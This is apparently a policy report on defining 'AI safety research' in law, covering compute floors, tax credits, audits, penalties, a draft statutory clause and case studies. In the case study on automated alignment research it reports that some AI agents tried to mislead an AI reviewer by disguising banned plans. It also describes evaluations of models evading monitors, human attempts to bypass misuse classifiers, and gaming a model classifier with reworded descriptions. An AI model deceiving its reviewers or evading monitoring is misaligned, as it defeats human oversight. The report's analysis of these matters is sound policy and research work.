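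A developer could prove that it wrote its research plan before an experiment began by first sending the regulator a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan, but if anyone later changes a word, the new version will produce a different hash. The developer would also have to link each hash to particular jobs in its compute log. Otherwise it could file several plans for the same run and later show the inspector the most convenient one. This would cost almost nothing and would catch plans that the developer wrote afterwards, but not a capability project that it had described as safety research from the start.

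US tax officials are moving towards requiring more detail on each project. Form 6765, which companies use to claim the research credit, has a new Section G that becomes compulsory for most larger claimants for tax years beginning in 2026. A company lists its projects from the most expensive down until it has covered 80% of its research spending or reached 50 projects. For each one, it describes the information it was trying to discover and breaks down the costs, such as wages, supplies and rented computers. This makes it harder to claim the cost of a whole project, such as building a ship, and identify the experiments in it later.

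The company doesn't have to describe the remaining 20%. If a safety floor had the same rule, a developer that reported using 25% of its compute for safety research could leave 5% of its total compute unexplained, and a developer that wanted to cheat would put its relabelled work there. The regulator could fix this by sampling the unlisted projects at random. The law would also need to drop the 50-project limit, because teams of AI agents can run thousands of experiments, and the 50 largest might account for only a small part of the total.

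### Auditors, insiders and penalties

An inspector who reads only a project list has to trust that it matches what ran on the chips. Outside auditors can compare the list with the developer's logs, code and data. Lifland, who proposed regular reports on compute, describes some ways to evade such checks. A company might run AI research through its own public product, so that the work looked like ordinary customer use, and then bring the results back inside. It could also use another company's models. An auditor who saw only the developer's research cluster would miss both.

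Good audits are expensive, and the auditors would learn secrets worth billions. Auditors also need to be independent, because one that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to accept doubtful classifications to keep the client. The regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the developer. There may not be enough qualified auditors yet. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk and on government bodies to verify what they say. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that the state will need to strengthen the evaluation and assessment system this approach depends on.

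Whistleblowers can supply evidence that logs don't contain, such as a message in which a manager tells a team to put the word "safety" in its project titles. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 20% pledge came from former employees and anonymous insiders. The IRS pays people who report large tax violations between 15% and 30% of the money it collects as a result, and an AI regulator could offer similar rewards from fines. The regulator would have to investigate some mistaken or malicious tips, and the law would have to override confidentiality agreements and protect whistleblowers. This check may weaken as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer employees will know what a project was really for.

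All these checks depend on penalties. Suppose relabelling saves a developer $100 million a year, and the regulator catches it one year in five. A fine of $100 million would cost the developer only $20 million a year on average, so relabelling would still pay. To deter this, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, or the regulator would have to catch it more often. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which would be far too little here.

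But a heavy penalty for missing the floor would also make relabelling more tempting. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a 6% threshold, increasing the reward (by lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10%) raised the relabelled share of research by almost ten percentage points. A developer that honestly reports 22% should therefore face a much smaller penalty than one that falsely reports 25%. For example, the law could require the honest developer to make up the missing compute the following year, and fine it only if it failed again.

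Large penalties would also slow enforcement. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant accused of securities fraud is entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. A penalty for deliberately false safety reports would closely resemble one for fraud, so a federal agency would probably have to prove its case in court instead of before its own judges.

### Can reviewers judge safety research?

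Audits and approvals depend on a competent person being able to judge a project sensibly from its description. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best test of this so far, asked experienced researchers and AI models which of two AI safety proposals was better, and the results were fairly discouraging.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals on subjects such as controlling untrustworthy models. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

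Before these discussions, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise that figure, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

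They estimate that researchers agree with the expert labels on those pairs 77% of the time. The estimate is imperfect because it often compares scores from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

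With only 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points. The people might also have done better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* worked out that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A regulator's reviewers could take a day over each one. The commenter also objected that the best model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

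More time would fix some disagreements between reviewers. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. But even with a week, reviewers could still disagree if they had different expectations about things like how well a technique would work (23% of disagreements) or different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count (21%).

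A regulator would usually have to decide whether a project is safety research, which is easier than judging which of two safety projects is better, as in TASTE. Silva's two AI models almost always agreed on whether a paper was about safety or ethics. They agreed less often on whether that was one of its main goals, which is closer to a "dominant purpose" test. The disputed claims that reach a panel will also be harder to judge than average, whereas the 77% figure comes from pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better.

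Reviewers could check the narrow facts that a purpose test relies on, such as what the team measured. The law should not make eligibility depend on whether research is "promising", "important" or "likely to reduce risk", so a project that failed because the idea was poor would still qualify.

Expert panels help only if each member can judge the question on their own. If three reviewers decide independently and each has a 77% chance of being right, their majority will be right 87% of the time. If each has a 53% chance, the majority will be right only 54% of the time, so the regulator will have paid three reviewers for a result barely better than chance. Panels should therefore consist of people who work on the subject in question, and members should record how confident they are. When confident specialists still disagree, the law needs a default rule, which should be stricter for a cap than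 for a tax credit.

The results are a stronger reason not to let AI models make final decisions. Changing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. A classifier with the same bias might favor a company that repeats the words of the statute, much as the Pentagon's reviewers accepted projects with "the proper phrases" in 1970. The company could also test different descriptions on a similar model until one passed.

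AI models may still help find facts, such as whether a project's code later appeared in a commercial training run. A regulator could use them to search millions of logs and choose cases for people to examine. It shouldn't rely only on a model built by the company under investigation.

### Who decides what an unclear word means

If a developer disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can sue, and the case may depend on what the law means by "safety research". For 40 years, US federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, which helped NIH win the stem cell case over the word "research". The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was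 passed, but they don't have to follow it.

Suppose Congress required "AI safety research" without defining it, and an agency decided that making a coding agent finish more tasks without errors didn't count. A developer could point out that many researchers include reliability in safety, and a judge might agree. The judge could consider the agency's technical knowledge, but it wouldn't settle the question. Courts in different regions could also reach different answers, and developers and auditors would have to wait for a higher court to resolve the disagreement.

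Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can avoid this by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term. A court then mainly checks that the agency stayed within that power and explained its reasoning. Section 41 does something similar for software that a company builds for its own use. It excludes this software from the research credit except where regulations allow it, and those regulations created the stricter test for internal software.

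A safety law could name the harms and the main exclusions, then authorise the agency to define qualifying research further by regulation within those limits. The agency could add new subjects or set the threshold for capability spillover. It couldn't remove bias from the list of harms or add ordinary product reliability to the qualifying research if Congress had decided otherwise. The limits would also help defend the law against a claim that Congress had given away its power, because the Constitution requires Congress to give an agency at least an "intelligible principle" to follow.

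*Loper Bright* applies to federal courts reviewing federal agencies, but the frontier AI laws enacted so far are state laws, and state courts have their own rules on how much weight to give an agency's interpretation. Drafters in California or New York would still be wise to expressly delegate the definition to an agency, since that makes the legislature's intention clear under any of those rules.

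Even a properly delegated definition can be too vague. The Constitution requires a law that punishes people to give them fair notice of what it forbids. Courts allow more vagueness in laws that grant subsidies. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law directing a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants, but acknowledged that such words could raise serious vagueness problems in a criminal law or a system of regulation.

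A definition that works in a grant programme, or perhaps a tax credit, may be too vague for a safety floor with $500 million fines. If "safety research" has no clear limits, a developer can argue that it could not have known its reported 25% was really 19%. Courts usually accept more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. A drafter can make the law easier to defend by letting developers request a binding decision before they start a project, and by reserving the largest fines for reports that the developer knew were false. A company that told the agency everything and followed its advice would then be safe even if a court later disagreed with the agency.

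An independent researcher has less use for a binding decision, because she often starts testing a model without knowing what she will find. If the law that protects her is unclear, she may face prosecution for computer intrusion. Judges sometimes resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, but by then she has been charged and has had to pay a lawyer. The law should therefore protect anyone who reasonably believed that her work qualified, and require the prosecutor to show that she had no such belief.

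## Trying a draft definition on hard cases

Even an agency with good auditors and clear legal powers needs a written definition to apply. The clause below is an example of a safety floor written for this report, and no legislature has considered it. It starts at 5% of compute, the starting level that Lifland and colleagues suggest.

> 1. *Floor.* A frontier developer must devote to qualifying work at least 5% of the compute it uses in each calendar year.
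> 2. *Purpose.* Work qualifies only if its dominant purpose is to answer an open question about how to detect, prevent or reduce a danger in paragraph 3. Before starting, the developer must file a plan that states the question, at least two approaches to it, and how the answer could change what developers do.
> 3. *Subjects.* The dangers are (a) AI systems that mislead the people who use or oversee them, or that evade human control; (b) AI systems that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack; (c) people bypassing a system's safeguards; and (d) theft of model weights. Basic research on how models work internally need not address a listed danger, but may make up at most a tenth of the required share. Running a product, a safeguard or an unchanged test does not qualify.
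> 4. *Exclusion.* Work does not qualify if, when it began, a competent developer would have expected it to make any AI model more capable in general or cheaper to train.
> 5. *Publication.* Work counts only after the developer publishes the results and code. An auditor the agency chooses may let the developer withhold model weights, a model's architecture, and details that would help someone cause harm.
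> 6. *Counting.* The developer counts the chip-hours it used, converted at the agency's rates. If a job also serves another purpose, the developer counts only the extra chip-hours that the qualifying work required.
> 7. *Agency.* The agency may define the terms in paragraphs 2 to 6 by regulation, and may add subjects for future projects. It may not remove a subject or allow general improvements in reliability to qualify.

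A real bill would also need penalties and a rule for work that somebody else funds. The main parts have these origins:

| Part | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Section 41's rule about uncertainty, and the "dominant purpose" wording in Australia's tax incentive |
| Subjects | The eight areas listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, cut down and rewritten as dangers |
| Exclusion | Larsen and Dean's "any positive capabilities effects", limited to effects a developer could foresee, as in Ball's draft Act |
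| Publication | The floor proposed by Lifland and colleagues |
| Counting | The job logs proposed by Larsen and Dean, which let an inspector separate one job's chip-hours from another's |
| Agency | Section 41's express delegation on internal software |

### Training that makes a model more honest and more useful

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes training models on logic problems, some of which have no answer. The model should solve the ones it can and decline the rest. Standard reinforcement learning could collapse when all of a model's attempts at a problem earned a negative reward, because the model had no correct response to learn from. The new method, Anchor, adds a correct response to the model's own attempts, so training always includes a good example. It beat the alternatives on both sets of problems.

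The work has a safety purpose, because a model that invents an answer to an impossible question misleads its user. But the training also rewards the model for solving problems, and a competent developer would expect a fix for stalled training to help with other kinds of reasoning. The exclusion in paragraph 4 therefore rules the project out. If the team had trained the model only to decline impossible questions, the project would probably have qualified.

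A better honesty score wouldn't prove that a project was honesty research. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers trained two Qwen models on data designed to make them honest. For comparison, they used Alpaca, a general set of chat instructions and answers, which also produced high honesty scores. When a DeepSeek model rewrote the Alpaca answers, the scores fell to about their level before training, so the effect may have come from who wrote the answers. Whatever the cause, a developer could point to a higher honesty score after ordinary chat training. The plan in paragraph 2 would have to show that the project set out to study honesty from the start.

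### Interpretability built into training

Interpretability could make training faster. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises the possibility of using knowledge of a model's internal workings to choose better training data or speed up its answers. The company Guide Labs has tested a similar idea in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). They trained models that pass much of their computation through a layer of concepts people can understand, so a user can trace an answer to particular concepts and training documents.

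Their main model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish a large saving in compute. The team also compared models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of compute and found that the layer imposed a small, fixed penalty.

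On that evidence the exclusion doesn't apply. The project names none of the dangers in paragraph 3, so it would count as basic research, within the limit of a tenth. The developer could count the whole comparison, because it trained the models in it only to learn from them. Steerling-8B is a usable product, so only the extra cost of making it interpretable would count. The concept layer holds 4% of the model's parameters. If training that layer took a similar share of the compute, about 4% of the training run would qualify, along with the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens (pieces of text) with concepts.

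The verdict would change if earlier controlled tests had shown the concept layer reaching the same performance with less compute. The next project to use the layer would then have a foreseeable capability benefit, even with an identical plan.

### A dangerous-capability evaluation

According to Lifland and colleagues, METR got AI companies to answer questions or run benchmarks for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Suppose one of those benchmarks tests whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. A developer could count the chip-hours for the first run, provided its plan explained what each possible result would mean.

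That condition is stricter than it sounds, because the agency could reject a plan that promised only to "assess biological risk" with a written exam on viruses. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what was measured and which claims the measurement supports. Passing the exam would show that a model knows about viruses, but would leave open whether it could guide a novice through the laboratory work.

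The same benchmark would stop qualifying if the developer ran it unchanged on the next model, because paragraph 3 excludes routine tests, or if the developer planned to train a model on the tasks. Developers would probably raise borderline cases often. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

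### Misuse classifiers in a live product

A misuse classifier is a separate model or detector that looks for and blocks dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one such system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 real conversations with Claude and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems by how often human attackers found serious weaknesses, how long it took them, what each system cost, and how much live traffic it refused in its first week. The best one uses a cheap detector that reads the main model's internal activity, followed by a more thorough check.

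The comparison qualifies easily because it had a question, several designs and a trial, and it was about people bypassing safeguards. Running the winning system afterwards does not qualify, though it probably prevents more harm than most research papers. If the law counted live classifiers, Larsen and Dean's imaginary company would meet four-fifths of a 5% floor without doing any research.

The first week of live use is harder to classify because the system was protecting customers and producing data at the same time. The developer would have run it anyway, so its chip-hours don't count under paragraph 6. If the developer had run a second classifier on the same conversations only to compare the two, without letting it block anything, the second classifier's chip-hours would count.

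### AI agents that do alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its scores on several safety benchmarks, and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on larger models too.

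This project fits the clause better than most human research would. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its motivation, method and data, and the system locked the text before anyone saw the results. One AI monitor checked the agent's code against the rules, and another rejected the proposal if the code did anything materially different from what the paper described. A regulator could ask for the same comparison between a developer's plan and its code. The comparison would need to be careful, because eight of the 1,601 proposals involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a banned plan.

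The capability evidence is incomplete because the researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but had no reason to reject one that raised them. A developer claiming credit would need to check for gains as well. Most of the methods trained a small model on its own outputs, so a large gain doesn't seem foreseeable, and the work qualifies. It wouldn't qualify if the developer had planned to use the same agents on coding benchmarks, which might require little more than changing their target. Under their stricter default, Westover and Sheffield might well count developing such a system as capability research from the beginning.

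This research would count for almost nothing toward the developer's floor. At half an hour each, the 1,601 training runs come to about 800 chip-hours, not counting the compute used to run the agents and the tests. A developer with 100,000 chips running all year would need about 44 million chip-hours to meet a 5% floor, so these runs would supply about 1/55,000 of the requirement.

The clause also doesn't require the research to be right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They think the danger is greatest for questions without a clear test of success, whereas Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that benchmarks can measure. A developer trying to use up 44 million chip-hours could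 generate an enormous amount of less reliable research on questions without such a test. Publication would let outsiders look for the errors, but only if they had time to read all the research.

### Protecting model weights and auditing for bias

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. The files are very large, so a slow connection gives the company more time to notice a theft. Under the clause, operating this limit would count as routinely running a safeguard, and it uses hardly any chips anyway. An experiment in which a hired team tried to steal a dummy model under two different limits would qualify. The developer could publish which limit worked better and ask to withhold anything that would help a real thief.

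The purpose limb is not much help here, because a company would build the same defence for safety or for commercial reasons.

The study with the AI agents also includes something close to a fairness audit. One of the ten failures it covered was social bias, meaning that a person's demographic group determined what the model wrote. The researchers measured this before and after training. The plan, monitoring and published code were like those for deception, but the bias work would not count because paragraph 3 does not include discrimination. It could qualify if it tested whether a model gives some groups false information, because such a model would be misleading its users.

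In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten failures at once, so nobody could say which chip-hours went to bias. Under the extra-cost rule, the developer could still count nearly all of the work, because leaving bias out would probably not have made it much shorter.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test separately. The purpose column is based only on the main aim, the relevance column on whether the work contributes directly to reducing harm, and the list and capability columns on paragraphs 3 and 4 of the clause.

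| Case | Purpose | Relevance | List | Capability effect | Publication | Whole clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Built-in interpretability | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation, first run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Running misuse classifiers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
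| AI agents doing alignment research | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably | Yes | Mostly |
| Operating weight protection | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bias audit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests differ most on weight protection and live classifiers. Both protect people now, and neither is mainly research. A relevance test would count both as research, along with everything else in the table except the interpretability project, so a developer could meet most of the floor by running its normal safeguards. If a legislature wants developers to run good classifiers and guard their weights, it should require that in a separate section, because including those activities in the definition of research would reduce the amount of research done and still not guarantee the protection.

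The clause seems to give the wrong answer for the honest-reasoning project. The project passes four of the five tests, and many people would expect a safety law to encourage this sort of work.

### Repairing the exclusion

The obvious repair is to allow modest gains in capability:

> 4. *Exclusion.* Work does not qualify if, at the start, a competent developer would have expected it to save the developer at least half as many chip-hours as it uses, either directly or through an equivalent gain in general capability.

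Suppose the honesty project uses 2 million chip-hours, and the developer could expect the better reasoning to be worth 800,000 chip-hours. The benefit is 40% of the compute used, so the project now qualifies. If the developer could instead expect the method to save 5 million chip-hours on its next big training run, the project would still fail, which also seems right.

But the new wording rewards waste. The developer with the 5-million-hour saving can qualify by using more than 10 million chip-hours on the project instead of 2 million. It could run every experiment six times and call this replication, which is good scientific practice. It would then get credit for 12 million chip-hours that the original clause excluded completely.

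Subtracting the expected benefit from the credit would remove that cliff. The honesty project would earn 1.2 million chip-hours. The other project would earn nothing at its original size, but 7 million if the developer padded it to 12 million. Developers could still increase their credit by padding projects, as they can under any rule that counts inputs. The agency would also need to estimate the capability gain for every project.

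The repair also weakens the exclusion of ordinary product training. The original wording stopped a developer from counting general chat training, because that plainly makes a model more capable. Under the new wording, the developer could argue that its latest round of training was expensive and would bring only a small improvement, and could point to the higher honesty scores that such training sometimes produces. Only the purpose limb would still exclude it. With a 5% floor, that weakness may be acceptable for the sake of admitting useful honesty research. With a 25% floor it probably isn't, unless audits have shown that the agency can tell such research from product training.

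How the agency measures "general capability" could decide whether a method qualifies, even if the definition's wording stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. If the agency used this measure, the honest-reasoning method would show no capability gain, because it works entirely through reinforcement learning. But a reinforcement learning method that made coding agents twice as good would also show no gain. Paragraph 7 should therefore require the agency to test finished models too.

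### Changing the clause into a tax credit

For a tax credit, the repaired exclusion is good enough, and the list could be longer. Discrimination could go back on the list, and the bias audit would then qualify. Live classifiers should stay out, because the government would otherwise be paying for something developers already run.

The counting rule would have to count dollars spent above a consistently defined base instead of chip-hours. A developer with no taxable profit gets nothing from an ordinary credit. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays the company in cash, or letting the company sell the credit to another company. A refundable credit makes relabelling more attractive, because a start-up with no profits could get cash for a false claim.

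The publication limb can stay, and the delegation should go to the Treasury, with help from a technical agency.

### Changing it into a protection for researchers

A law that protects independent researchers would keep very little of the clause. These researchers have no quota to fill, so the law should drop the floor, the counting rule and the exclusion for capability gains. It should also drop the requirement to file a plan in advance, since someone who finds a flaw by accident could not have done so. The purpose limb could instead cover anyone who acts in good faith and primarily to find or reduce harm, including a person who reasonably but wrongly believes that the law covers her work.

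*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) offers a better model for the list. Its draft amendment would add "unsafe model behaviors" to a Pentagon programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. The phrase describes what a researcher finds rather than the field she works in, so it would cover a new kind of failure immediately. It would not work in a floor, because a developer could call almost any error unsafe.

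The results for the seven cases also differ. Running a classifier is not research, but an outsider who looks for ways to get past it needs protection as much as anyone. Someone who audits a chatbot for bias by posing as applicants of different races also needs protection, because this might break the company's rules on accounts.

Protection from prosecution would not be enough for either of them. Klyman and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service forbid much of this research, and that a company can ban a researcher's account. Some companies told them they would not change their policies until the government required it. An exemption from copyright law would still leave researchers exposed to computer-crime charges. The law would therefore have to bind companies as well as prosecutors. It would also have to replace the part of the definition about publication with a duty to report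 a dangerous flaw to the developer first. The agency could set safety rules, such as how to handle other people's data, but it should not be able to narrow the list.
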